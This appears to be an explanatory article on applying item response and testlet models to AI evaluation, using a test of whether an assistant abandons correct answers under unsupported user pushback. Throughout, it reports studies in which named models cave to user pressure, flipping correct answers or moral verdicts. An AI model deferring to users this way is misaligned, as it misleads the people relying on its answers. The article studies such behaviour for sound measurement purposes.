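# Measuring how consistently an AI system behaves: scoring clusters of related questions with item response and testlet models

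## What is being measured, and the assumption that related questions break

Evaluators of AI systems often want to know how a system tends to behave, for instance whether it defers to users who are wrong. One question is not enough to establish that, so they ask many related ones and combine the answers into a score. Researchers in psychometrics, a field that developed around school examinations and personality questionnaires, have worked on the same problem for about a century. Their main tool is item response theory (IRT), a family of models that give the probability of each answer from a property of the test-taker and properties of the question. Ordinary IRT assumes that the questions have nothing in common except the trait they measure. AI evaluators routinely break this assumption by asking about one scenario in several wordings. Testlet models extend IRT to questions that come in such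 groups.

### Forty answers about eight scenarios

Suppose an evaluator wants to measure whether an assistant keeps a correct factual answer when the user says, without giving a reason, that it seems wrong and asks if the assistant is sure. The evaluator writes eight scenarios, each around a different question, and words each scenario in five ways. This gives 40 probes. A probe is one question or task whose answer gets a score (psychometricians call it an item). The five wordings of a scenario form a cluster. A response scores 1 if the assistant keeps its answer and 0 if it gives way.

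Suppose the assistant holds on 30 of the 40 probes, a rate of 75%. The probes come in groups of five nearly identical questions. If the answer to one wording always fixed the answers to the other four, the evaluator would have eight independent observations instead of 40. The closer the assistant comes to that extreme, the less evidence the 40 answers provide.

The example starts from a correct answer because a challenge can also lead a model to correct a wrong one, and an evaluator who pooled right and wrong starting answers would count those corrections as caving. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) put a bare challenge of this kind to four small open models after multiple-choice questions. The models dropped between 3.6% and 19.7% of their correct answers, depending on the model, the question set and the length of reply allowed. The same challenge led one of them, Qwen3-4B, to correct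 43% of its wrong answers when it had room to reason, and its overall accuracy rose by 5.7 points. Even with correct starting answers, a high score does not guarantee good judgement. When Lee made another model, OLMo-2 7B, answer the challenge at once with no reasoning, it never changed any answer, right or wrong, and a system like that would score 40 out of 40.

Models differ greatly in how firmly they keep to a correct answer, and accuracy alone does not reveal these differences. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, showed seven models a coherent argument for a wrong option after each had answered correctly, and the models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers. These rates are not comparable with Lee's, because an argument is a stronger push than a bare "are you sure?". The kind of push can also change how models rank. Huang and Zhang (2026),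 in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed conversations with closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with and without one added line of pushback. Some lines asserted the opposite opinion and others only disputed the answer. On moral questions, the rankings of ten models under these two kinds of pushback were almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation of −0.01. An opposing opinion stated fairly confidently moved gpt-5-mini's verdicts by 38 percentage points, while a mild dispute moved them by 5. "Holding under pushback" may therefore be two or more dispositions, and the example covers only one of them, holding against a challenge that offers no reason.

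### Dispositions, traits and three meanings of consistency

A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way under the relevant conditions. The standard philosophical example is fragility. A glass that sits unbroken on a shelf for years is still fragile, because it would break if someone struck it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the usual analysis as pairing stimulus conditions with characteristic manifestations. Here the stimulus is an unsupported challenge to a correct answer, and the manifestation is that the assistant keeps the answer. An evaluator has to make that challenge to learn whether the assistant has the disposition.

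None of this requires a view about what goes on inside the system. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) uses the term "latent disposition" for something inferred from behaviour across prompts and contexts, and adds that a model may be suggestible without holding beliefs. The evaluator also can't just ask the assistant whether it is steadfast, because what a model says it favours may not match what it does. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) describes language models that endorse thinking before acting and then often recommend impulsive actions.

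Psychometricians represent the strength of a disposition by a number, θ, and call it a latent trait because they infer it from answers and never observe it. Computing such a number does not show that it describes the system. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) offer a usable test: a profile that comes from a trait should recur across items, framings and tasks. Answers can also be systematic for reasons other than a trait, such as response bias, a tendency to choose one end of the scale or one labelled option regardless of the question.

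So a trait implies consistency of some sort. Unfortunately people use that word for at least three things.

One kind of consistency is getting the same answer when the identical probe is run again. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports running each of 200 test instances five times with the same prompt and settings. On average, 92.3% of the runs agreed with the most common result for that instance. That is high, but a little less impressive than it looks, because when only two results are possible, the majority is always at least 60% of five runs. Repeatability is also easy to get. Truong and Koyejo (2025) note in *AI Measurement Science* that models are often deterministic at temperature zero, the setting that removes randomness from the choice of each word.

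Another is giving the same answer across wordings. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) finds that models give a single answer across all paraphrases for roughly 70% to 85% of benchmark questions, and two to four different answers for the rest. An answer might change because a paraphrase asks something slightly different, but *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) uses paraphrases validated for sameness of meaning and still finds behaviour much less stable than average accuracy suggests. Averages hide the problem because, when the wording changes, newly correct answers can offset newly wrong ones. Performance drops well below ordinary accuracy if only questions answered correctly every time count.

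The last is the same conduct in different situations, which is closest to what people mean by a disposition. It can fail badly. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), three models (Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1) almost completely reversed their sycophancy, or tendency to defer to the user, between a set-up where they had filled in a questionnaire about themselves earlier in the same session and one where the questionnaire was out of context. The correlation was about −0.9, while behaviour on the other tasks stayed stable. The paper's explanation is that describing oneself as independent-minded primes independent behaviour while the description remains in context.

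In individual cases too, a model can give repeatable answers and still change its verdict when a user disagrees. Huang and Zhang give the example of a short story in which the narrator pours water on an open wound to clean it. Anthropic's sonnet-5 judged this acceptable in all 21 of its initial answers, but changed its verdict to "wrong" after one line from a fairly confident user who disagreed. Across all the stories on which sonnet-5's initial answers were unanimous, the same line raised its switching rate by 17.5 percentage points.

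The assistant that scored 30 out of 40 could have reached that score in very different ways. It may have held firm on every wording of six scenarios and given way on every wording of the other two, which would make it perfectly consistent across wordings but quite inconsistent across scenarios. Or it may have given way on ten wordings scattered over all eight scenarios, which would mean that it is sensitive to phrasing and has no particular trouble with any one scenario.

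### From answers to a trait: the logistic models

Item response theory (IRT) starts from a table with one row for each respondent, usually one AI model in one fixed configuration, and one column for each probe. Averaging a row gives a respondent the same credit for holding its position against gentle doubt as against insistent doubt. IRT accounts for the difference by placing respondents and probes on a common scale.

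The simplest version is the one-parameter logistic model, also called the Rasch model after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives each respondent a trait value θ and each probe a difficulty b:

P(hold) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

The probability depends only on the gap between θ and b, and it is one half when they are equal. The term "difficulty" comes from examinations; in the example it means how hard it is to keep to the answer on that probe. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so a common convention gives the respondents a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

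An assistant with θ = 1 is one standard deviation steadier than average. On a probe with b = 0, the gap θ − b is 1, so the probability of holding is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 0.731. On a harder probe with b = 2, the gap is −1 and the probability falls to 1 / (1 + exp(1)), or 0.269.

The two-parameter model lets probes differ in quality as well as difficulty. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) states it with an AI system as the test-taker:

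P(hold) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The new quantity a, the discrimination, is always positive and controls how steeply the probability rises with θ. We can compare a steady assistant at θ = 1 with a yielding one at θ = −1 on probes that all have b = 0.

| Discrimination a | Steady assistant holds | Yielding assistant holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.378 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.119 |

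A probe with a = 0.5 barely separates the two. A challenge would have a low a if its wording were so confusing that steady and yielding models both answered it more or less at random. As a grows without limit, the curve approaches a step, where every respondent above b holds and every respondent below b gives way.

Both models assume that more of the trait always makes a 1 more likely. This is harmless in the example, where 1 just means "held". It would be wrong if 1 meant "behaved well" and good behavior required a moderate amount of the trait. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* gives unbiased decisions as an example where success requires the trait to fall within a narrow band.

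Determinism also changes how one interprets these models, as Truong and Koyejo note. At temperature zero the assistant either holds on a given probe every time or never does, so 0.731 cannot be the share of repeated runs on which it holds. It is more naturally read as the share of respondents at that θ that hold on the probe, or the share of probes of that kind on which the assistant holds. On that reading, it matters a good deal whether five probes were drawn separately from that kind or are five versions of one probe.

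### Local independence

To estimate θ from 40 answers, the model needs the probability of the whole pattern of answers. It gets this by multiplying. Writing y₁ for the answer to the first probe, y₂ for the second, and so on:

P(y₁, y₂, …, y₄₀ | θ) = P(y₁ | θ) × P(y₂ | θ) × … × P(y₄₀ | θ)

The vertical bar means "given". This equation expresses local independence, the assumption that once θ is known, the answer to one probe gives no further information about the answer to another. Researchers apply the same assumption directly to AI systems. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) uses a one-parameter model to study how much cultural knowledge language models can reach in different prompt languages, and lists the same product of probabilities among its assumptions.

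Answers may still be strongly related across all respondents. The sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Neil Henry illustrate this with a table of a thousand people who report whether they read journal A and journal B.

| | Read both | Only A | Only B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (1,000) | 260 | 240 | 140 | 360 |
| Higher education (500) | 240 | 160 | 60 | 40 |
| Lower education (500) | 20 | 80 | 80 | 320 |

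Education accounts for all of the association between reading journal A and reading journal B in this sample. Overall, 52% of people who read A also read B, compared with 28% of those who don't read A. But among the more educated, 60% read B whether or not they read A, and among the less educated, 20% do. Because the association disappears within each group, the overall difference isn't evidence that reading one journal leads people to the other.

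This is why the independence is "local". Andrich (1991), in *Local Independence and Latent Class Analysis*, traces the term to Lazarsfeld and Henry and explains that the zero correlation holds among people at the same point. In IRT, the trait takes the place of education in the table. Assistants that hold in one scenario will tend to hold in another, because some assistants are steadier than others. Among assistants with the same θ, that association should disappear.

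The independence assumption is at least plausible for answers to different scenarios, but mostly not for answers to five wordings of the same scenario. The difficulties b account for a scenario that is hard for every assistant, and a low θ accounts for an assistant that gives way everywhere. But if an assistant is shaky on one scenario in particular, perhaps because it has only partly learned the fact in question, it will tend to give way on all five wordings, and neither its θ nor the difficulties account for that.

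There is good reason to expect such pockets. Huang and Zhang measured each model's uncertainty on each story by how evenly its initial answers split. A fairly confident opposing opinion moved verdicts about 40 percentage points more where the model's answers had been almost evenly split than where they had been unanimous. Lee found that a model's confidence in its first answer partly predicted whether it would give in, though Qwen3-4B still abandoned 11% of the correct answers it had given with at least 90% confidence. To the extent that confidence depends on the underlying question, it is common to every wording of that question. The association between answers that remains after accounting for the trait is called local dependence, and it can be tested for statistically in real answers.

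Suppose an assistant has θ = 1 and is asked five wordings of a question, all with b = 0 and a = 1, so that it holds on each with probability 0.731. Under local independence, the chance that it gives way on all five is 0.269⁵, or about 0.0014 (one in 700). If the wordings are in effect copies, the chance is 0.269, more than one in four. A model that assumes independence will then treat a cluster of five zeros as very unlikely for a steady assistant, when it is fairly ordinary.

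The same thing happens to evidence in the assistant's favour. One hold on such a probe is 2.7 times as likely from an assistant at θ = 1 as from one at θ = −1. Five independent holds raise that ratio to 148, while five holds on copies of the same probe leave it at 2.7. Real clusters will fall somewhere between, but the equation above can't be used to estimate where, because it assumes that responses are independent given θ.

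Reporting a plain percentage also relies on local independence. Truong and Koyejo give a proof that under the one-parameter model the total score holds all the information about θ, because when the 40 probabilities are multiplied, θ and the answers appear together only in the factor exp(θ × total). This is the best available defence of reporting only "30 out of 40", but multiplying the probabilities assumes local independence. Without it, a score of 30 from six whole clusters is different evidence from a 30 scattered over eight, yet the one-parameter model gives both the same θ and the same margin of error.

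### Where the testlet came from

Examiners faced this problem long before language models. Candidates in a reading test spend several minutes on a passage, and asking only one question about it would waste that time, so test writers ask several. In *What's a Testlet and Why Do We Need Them?*, Wainer, Bradlow and Wang (2007) point out that it gets harder and harder to ask something new about a 250-word passage, until another question adds too little independent information to be worth asking.

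Wainer and Kiely (1986) proposed the "testlet", a bundle of items that stay together, in *CATs, Testlets, and Test Construction*, a research report that appeared as a journal article the following year. They were responding to a problem in computerised adaptive testing, in which an algorithm picks each question based on the answers so far. The algorithm can easily place a question next to one that gives away its answer. This is less likely within a bundle that experts have read through as a unit.

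The adaptive version of the ASVAB, the US military's entrance test, shows what can go wrong without testlets. Its reading section had passages of about 300 words with five questions each. The designers wanted to score it with ordinary IRT, but questions on the same passage were unlikely to be locally independent, so they asked one question per passage and cut the passages to about 120 words. This removed the dependence but also changed what the section measured. Wainer and colleagues report that the new section correlated only 0.38 with the old one, compared with a median of 0.72 for the other sections, and that it correlated more with word knowledge than before. An AI evaluator who keeps only one wording per scenario faces a milder form of the same risk, because the score then depends on which wording they keep.

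The alternative was to treat each bundle of related questions, or testlet, as the unit. Wainer and colleagues cite a theorem Paul Rosenbaum proved in 1988, that a single trait can still account for the relations between testlets even when independence fails within them. Later testlet models add a term to the logistic equation for each respondent on each testlet, which can account for an assistant being less steady on one scenario than on others.

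Paraphrased probes resemble questions on a passage because each set shares the same material. They differ in two ways, one of which makes the answers less dependent on each other and the other more. First, candidates read all the questions on a passage in one sitting, so one question can give them a hint about the next. An evaluator can put every probe in a fresh conversation, as Meyer and colleagues did with their questionnaire items, so that nothing carries over between answers. Second, the fifth question on a passage can ask about a different sentence, but a fifth paraphrase repeats the same question and adds information only to the extent that its wording changes what the assistant does.

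## Designing clusters that separate a disposition from the wording

Suppose all 40 probes in the pushback test end with "Do you stand by your answer?" and list "yes" as the first option. A steady assistant will answer "yes", but so will one that says "yes" to most things and one that tends to pick the first option. No statistical model can distinguish the three afterwards, because they give the same answers to every probe. The evaluator has to write probes that the three would answer differently.

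Designing a cluster that separates a disposition from the wording takes five steps: defining the disposition, choosing different situations in which it could show, wording each situation in several ways, writing reversed versions, and balancing the labels and positions of the options.

### Defining the disposition

A usable definition of a disposition specifies the conditions, the behaviour, and any similar-looking behaviour that does not count. For yielding to pushback, changing an answer for a good reason does not count. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) defines "unsupported yielding" as leaving a correct answer when the user adds no new information, and "rational updating" as correcting a wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to ask each model every question once without pushback and sort the questions by whether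 that model gets them right.

The definition also determines which features of the challenge have to stay fixed. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) identify a feature that varied in SycEval, a benchmark whose published result is that models give in more to an objection that comes before they answer than to one that comes after. In the weaker versions of the test, the early objection named an alternative answer and the late one did not. Gupta and colleagues added a late objection that names an answer. Across five tests, naming an answer raised the rate at which models followed the user by 14 to 49 percentage points. With naming held fixed, the timing effect reversed in three of the five. In the running example, then, either every challenge should name an alternative or none should. Leaving the alternative out fits the definition better, since the disposition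 is holding against a challenge that offers no reason.

Each probe also needs a control in which the user asks again without objecting, since models sometimes change their answers anyway. In Huang and Zhang's conversations without pushback, Anthropic's haiku-4.5 changed 26% of its answers on some long arithmetic problems. Without the control, an evaluator would have attributed changes like these to the user's pressure.

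### Varying the situation and the wording

Using different situations helps separate a general disposition from a peculiarity of one topic. If all eight scenarios were about geography, a high score might only mean that the assistant is sure of its geography. Topic can matter a great deal. Huang and Zhang found that, on questions where gpt-5-mini's initial answers were split, a fairly confident opposing opinion moved it 61 points more on moral stories than on arithmetic problems.

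The mix of clear and borderline questions also affects the score. Sonnet-5 moved by 17.5 points on moral stories where its initial answers were unanimous and by 91.7 on the ten where they were most nearly split. Its average over all 240 stories was 25.5 because most were clear-cut for it. A test with equal numbers of each kind would give the same model a score of about 55. Evaluators should therefore decide on the mix in advance and report results for clear and borderline questions separately.

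Several wordings of each scenario let an evaluator separate an assistant's reaction to the scenario from its reaction to the phrasing. This is easier when all eight scenarios use the same five templates. If the third template makes every assistant waver, the evaluator can see the effect across scenarios and allow for it. With five unrelated paraphrases per scenario, the effect of a wording is much harder to separate from the effect of its scenario.

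Formatting instructions also count as wording, and automatically graded tests usually include one, such as "answer with the letter only". Gupta and colleagues moved this instruction from the user's objection to the original question, with slight rewording. On the same 36 questions, caving rose by 19.0 points in Qwen2.5-3B and fell by 7.8 points in Qwen3-4B. Anyone using a single template would have mistaken this effect of wording for a difference between the models. Reply length needs the same care, since Lee found that the balance between abandoned correct answers and useful corrections depends on how much a model may write before it answers.

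### Reversing the question and balancing the options

In a forward-keyed probe, agreement indicates more of the trait. "Do you stand by your answer?" is forward-keyed, and "Do you want to change your answer?" is reverse-keyed. Asking each question with the options in both orders gives four versions of any wording.

| Final question | Order of options | Reply that counts as holding |
|---|---|---|
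| Do you stand by your answer? | yes, no | yes (first) |
| Do you stand by your answer? | no, yes | yes (second) |
| Do you want to change your answer? | yes, no | no (second) |
| Do you want to change your answer? | no, yes | no (first) |

A steady assistant holds on all four versions. An assistant that always says "yes" holds on two, and so does one that always picks the first option, but the evaluator can tell them apart because they fail on different versions. Every cluster should include all four versions, because if the reversed questions appeared in only some scenarios, the evaluator could mistake a difference between scenarios for an effect of reversal.

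Correcting for a bias towards "yes", which people tend to have, may be wrong for language models. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested for this bias with five models and nine tasks on legal texts, wording each question in five ways. One wording was a neutral choice between two options, and others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement. Braun concluded that in English the models lean towards "no", whether that means agreement or disagreement. The results in German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

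A preference for the first option could also explain the English result, because Braun's baseline was the neutral question, which always listed first the option that later became "yes". Comparing the "agree" and "disagree" questions is more direct. A consistent model answers "yes" to exactly one of each pair, so its two "yes" rates add up to 100%. In Braun's counts, Llama-3.1-8B answered "yes" to 67% of the "agree" questions and 59% of the "disagree" questions, a total of 126%. Three of the other models exceed 100% by 20 to 30 points, and GPT-4o falls 2 points short. By this measure, four of the five models lean towards "yes". Some of the excess may come from models overlooking the word "disagree", which is a reason to reverse a probe by changing what it asks about ("stand by", "change") instead of adding a negation.

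Huang and Zhang used this same sum in their study. They asked whether an action was wrong and, separately, whether it was acceptable, and defined the yes/no bias as

bias = P(yes | asked if wrong) + P(yes | asked if acceptable) − 1

On the moral stories, with no pushback, the bias was never more than 6.6 points in either direction. Under pushback it often shifted towards "no", by as much as 26.4 points for sonnet-4.6 when the user was certain. An evaluator therefore can't measure the bias once without pushback and subtract it from results under pushback. In a test with only one of the two phrasings, half of the shift, about 13 points in this case, would look like a change in the model's verdict.

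Averaging over both phrasings removes the bias only if it shifts the answers to each by the same amount and neither set of answers is already at its limit. If a model already answers "no" to one phrasing every time, the bias only partly cancels. Huang and Zhang therefore relied mainly on free replies that end in a fixed line stating the verdict. That format would also suit the running example, with the yes/no versions as a check.

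### When more of the trait is not better

Reversing the final question exposes a habit of saying "yes", but an assistant that never changes its mind would still score 40 out of 40. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) showed that this is a practical problem in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* They gave models factual questions along with a suggested answer that differed from the model's own. Half the suggestions were wrong, and half corrected a mistake. When the suggestion came from the user, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. Opus 5 looks much steadier by this measure, but it also adopted only 27% of suggestions attributed to a trustworthy source, such as a textbook or an expert, against 98% for Sonnet 5. Prompts meant to reduce sycophancy made models less likely to adopt suggestions from trustworthy sources as well as from users.

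One remedy is to measure willingness to update as a separate trait, with its own clusters. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) does this by asking each question in four conditions: plain, with pressure from the user, with relevant information, and with both. In the combined condition, the model's original answer, the user's answer and the answer the information supports all differ, so the model's choice shows whether it kept its original answer, followed the user or updated on the information.

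Another remedy is to change the response curve. For tendencies such as risk aversion, *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* replaces the ordinary rising curve with one that rises and then falls. In one of its examples, a system chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average ($15, against $10 and $5). A reckless system takes the 1% chance and an overcautious one takes the $10, so success requires moderate risk aversion.

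The curve multiplies a rising logistic function by a falling one, which is why the paper calls it bilogistic. Writing σ(x) for 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), l and u for the lower and upper limits of the acceptable band, and r for half its width:

P(success) = A × σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ))

where a′ = a + exp(1/r) − 1 and A = 1 / σ(a′r)². The adjusted slope a′ makes the curve steeper when the band is narrow, and the factor A brings the peak up to exactly 1. As a result, a narrow band makes success harder to reach without making it less certain in the middle of the band. If u grows without limit, the falling part disappears and the ordinary two-parameter curve returns.

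In the gambling example, the band runs from −3 to 1, so r = 2. With a = 1, the adjusted slope is 1.65. The table compares the result to an ordinary curve with the same slope and a difficulty of −3.

| Risk aversion θ | Ordinary curve | Bilogistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| −3 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| −1 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The two curves make the same predictions for reckless systems but completely different ones for very cautious systems. An evaluator who fitted the ordinary curve to this probe would mistake the failures of a system at θ = 3 for signs of recklessness.

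The limits l and u come from an annotator model, GPT-4.1, which rates each probe against a written rubric with levels from −3 to +3. The evaluator then finds the θ that best fits the system's successes and failures. Because the limits don't come from the answers of a population of models, one system can be scored alone, but its score depends on the annotator. In a test, system prompts were used to push twelve models to seven levels of each of four tendencies. For most combinations of model and tendency, the estimated θ had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the instructed level, though for one small reasoning model the correlation was only 0.41 on risk. Adding the ratings to a predictor of success on unfamiliar benchmarks improved it slightly (by 0.019 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

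In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to 28 tendencies, including altruism, need for power and conformity. They specified ten contexts for each, drawn from high-risk settings such as financial advice and cybersecurity, and had GPT-4o write 8,376 three-option probes. One option fits the stated objective, one expresses the tendency, and one is wrong for an unrelated reason. GPT-5.1 then rated each probe without seeing the band of levels GPT-4o had aimed for. The two bands matched exactly for 30.5% of the probes, and both ends were within one level for 83.2%. This agreement is a weak basis for placing a model precisely on a seven-level scale. Romero and colleagues did not yet use the battery to estimate any model's tendencies.

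Every target band in the battery starts at −3 or ends at +3, the limits of the scale, so each probe can detect too much of the tendency or too little, but not both. Within the scale, the probes therefore behave much like ordinary rising or falling ones. The six kinds of band occur equally often, so half of the probes run in each direction, which is close to a balanced set of forward- and reverse-keyed probes. For pushback, two separate traits seem preferable to a band. A band would give low scores both to an assistant that caves and to one that ignores evidence, and the evaluator would want to know which problem the assistant had.

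### Separating the trait from the response bias

With probes in both directions, the separation takes only a few lines of algebra. Meyer and colleagues start from an equation for the answer x that respondent i gives to probe j on a rating scale with midpoint m:

x_ij = m + k_j(θ_i − m) + β_i + ε_ij

Here k_j is +1 for a forward-keyed probe and −1 for a reverse-keyed one, β_i is the respondent's bias towards the high or low end of the scale, and ε_ij is noise. The trait θ_i is in the units of the rating scale, so on a scale from 1 to 5 a neutral respondent has θ_i = 3.

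Setting k to +1 gives an expected answer of θ + β, and setting it to −1 gives 2m − θ + β. Call a respondent's average answers to the two kinds of probe F and R. The bias raises both averages by the same amount, and the trait moves them in opposite directions. Subtracting one average from the other therefore removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

estimated θ = m + (F − R) / 2

estimated β = (F + R) / 2 − m

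Suppose a model averages 4.2 on forward-keyed probes and 3.6 on reverse-keyed ones, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 3 is neutral. Half the difference is 0.3, so its trait score is 3.3, barely above neutral. Half the sum is 3.9, so its bias is 0.9. An evaluator with only the forward-keyed probes would report 4.2, which looks like a strong trait. An evaluator with only the reverse-keyed probes would subtract each answer from 6 and report 2.4, which is below neutral. The gap between the two reported scores is 1.8, twice the bias.

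Most questionnaires contain both kinds of probe, but in unequal numbers. If a share p of the probes is reverse-keyed, the usual score equals θ + (1 − 2p)β. With 20% reversed, the model above would score 3.84, and the bias disappears only when 50% are reversed.

The estimates go wrong near the ends of the scale, for the reason Huang and Zhang give about yes/no questions. With a true trait of 4.5 and a bias of 0.9, the forward average should be 5.4, but the scale stops at 5. The reverse average is 2.4. The formulas then produce a trait of 4.3 and a bias of 0.7, both too low.

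The same equation gives a test for a group of respondents. If trait and bias are independent, the covariance between F and R across respondents is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. The correlation is therefore negative when respondents differ mainly in the trait, because those with a high F have a low R, and positive when they differ mainly in bias. With enough probes for the noise to average out, the share of the variation that comes from bias is (1 + ρ) / 2, where ρ is the correlation between F and R.

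### What 56 models did on human questionnaires

Meyer and colleagues applied this test to 56 models, 46 open and 10 proprietary. They used 29 instruments (scales or tasks that each measure one trait). Five came from a 300-item personality questionnaire that 20,993 people had also answered. The other 24 came from a set of questionnaires and gambling tasks on risk, with data from 1,507 people for comparison. In the main analysis, each model received every item in a fresh conversation at temperature zero.

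On all five personality traits, the correlation between forward and reverse averages was negative in people (−0.69 to −0.82) and positive in models (+0.61 to +0.81). For neuroticism, which has items such as "I worry about things" and the reverse-keyed "I keep my cool", it was −0.82 in people and +0.68 in models. By the formula above, response bias accounts for 9% to 16% of the differences between people and 81% to 90% of the differences between models.

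Most models' estimates are near the midpoint on every trait. This doesn't fit well with the explanation that the trait's share is low because every model has the same strong personality, which would leave few differences to measure. Some models lean towards the high end and others towards the low end, which counts against a shared habit of agreeing to please as the cause.

The study also explains why so many questionnaires have seemed reliable when given to models. Psychometricians usually judge a scale partly by whether its items correlate with each other once the reverse-keyed ones have been recoded. Across the 29 instruments, the average correlation between items fell as the proportion of reverse-keyed items rose. The fall was almost a straight line in models (r = −0.95) and weaker in people (r = −0.41). On instruments with few or no reversed items, the models' answers correlated 0.61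 on average, which would normally pass as good evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced instruments, the average was about zero.

Bias alone can determine how well probes correlate. If models differ only in bias, with no noise, ten forward-keyed probes all correlate perfectly with one another. If five of the ten are reversed, recoding flips the bias on those five, so 20 of the 45 pairs correlate at +1 and the other 25 at −1, for an average of −0.11. The all-forward test looks flawless and the mixed test looks useless, though the models are the same and neither test has measured a trait.

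Several simpler explanations do not account for these results. Five models gave the same answer to every personality item, but the correlations between forward and reverse averages are still between +0.55 and +0.74 without them. Language models handle negation poorly, and reverse-keyed items often contain it, yet dropping the reversed items with negations changed these correlations by no more than 0.08. Meyer and colleagues also varied the prompting of the open models in ten ways, for example by showing earlier items, reading the models' probabilities directly or flipping the order of the options. The link between reversed items and apparent consistency stayed between −0.83 and −0.95. Flipping the order for every item does not balance the set, but flipping it for half the items might, and would take less work than rewriting them. The study did not test this.

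Size made little difference either. Splitting the models at 7.5 billion parameters changed the link by at most 0.09, and among open models from 1 to 70 billion parameters, bias shrank only slightly with size. The proprietary models were clearly less biased than the open ones, averaging 0.23 against 0.48, but still more biased than the average person, at 0.09. Ten proprietary models are too few to say much about how they differ from each other.

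### Whether the fault lies in the questionnaires or the models

Meyer and colleagues leave open whether their result means that models lack stable dispositions or that they have dispositions human questionnaires can't measure. An item such as "I like to go to parties" makes little sense for a system that has never been to one, so a model might answer it by habitually choosing certain numbers.

The gambling tasks are evidence that such items are not the only cause. Choosing between two lotteries requires no body or social life, yet these tasks showed the same pattern. Across the instruments that allowed the comparison, the average bias was larger for risk (0.51) than for personality (0.30). Further evidence comes from *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, in which Tosato, Helbling and colleagues rewrote the items of two personality questionnaires to suit language models,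 for example changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects". Answers to the new items varied about as much as answers to the originals. However, the rewritten items still ask a model to describe itself, so this result does not show that self-description is a sound method.

The same study measured how much small changes to the prompt shift personality scores. Tosato and colleagues put the questions in 250 orders and wrote 100 paraphrases of each. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to the same question typically had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Letting models reason before answering generally made their answers more variable, because they reached different justifications on different runs. Keeping earlier questions in the conversation made models below 50 billion parameters much less consistent and the few larger ones more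 consistent. Question order can only matter when earlier questions remain visible, so asking each question in a fresh conversation removes its effect. The effect of paraphrasing is harder to avoid, and in the larger models it added to the variation caused by reordering.

Ma, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond BFI*, also found that minor changes to the prompt altered scores on a standard personality questionnaire. Their replacement test asks models to link thousands of ordinary words to "comedy" or "tragedy", and gives more repeatable results. But the standard prompt always names "comedy" first, so a model that favours the first label would consistently score as an optimist.

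Answers can also be too uniform. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) asked 37 models to fill in workplace questionnaires as particular employees would. Within a questionnaire, the models' answers varied much less than those of real employees, with a standard deviation of 0.79 compared with 1.19. The models' answers were also too coherent, which inflates a scale's measured internal consistency.

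The results for concrete questions are more encouraging. When Huang and Zhang asked recent proprietary models whether a described action was wrong, the models showed little yes/no bias without pushback. This suggests that the 81% to 90% figure applies to self-description and abstract gambles, mostly in open models, and that researchers should measure the bias in a pushback test before assuming the figure applies there.

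There is also direct evidence that models differ in ways that depend on content. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open models rate words on 14 scales, such as how moral or how concrete each word is, for a total of 74.9 million ratings. Because every model rated the same words several times, Kriegmair and Wulff could divide each rating into the consensus about the word, the model's overall lean, the model's particular view of that word, and noise. Particular views accounted for 16.9% of the variation on average, ranging from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for its association with gender. These views were also coherent, in that a model's deviations on one scale were easier to predict from its own deviations on the other scales than from other models' deviations.

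This supports the idea that models have stable reactions to particular content, much like an assistant that is shaky on one scenario and firm on the rest. It provides less evidence about general traits. If a model rated every word as less moral than the other models did, that difference would count as part of its overall lean, which Kriegmair and Wulff label bias. But the model might be a harsher judge or might just prefer low numbers, and the ratings can't distinguish between the two without reversed scales.

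## Collecting the answers: which systems count as respondents, and how many are needed

The evaluator next has to decide what will answer the 40 pushback probes. In a school exam, each row of the answer table is a pupil. In an AI evaluation, a row could be a model, a model with a particular system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation), a character the model plays, or a single run. The formulas are the same in every case, but IRT estimates θ from differences between rows, so the choice of rows determines what θ measures.

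### What a row of the table stands for

Usually, each row of the table is a different model run under its normal settings. θ then measures each model relative to the others in the table. Because the mean θ is fixed at 0, an assistant that scores +1 among pliable models might score −1 among steadier ones.

Models also differ in ways unrelated to the disposition. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, shows that latent factors extracted from benchmark scores are often proxies for model size. That work concerns capabilities, and dispositions may depend less on size. Still, a large model might hold firm in the pushback test mainly because it knows the facts better, so it's worth plotting θ against size and accuracy before interpreting θ as steadfastness.

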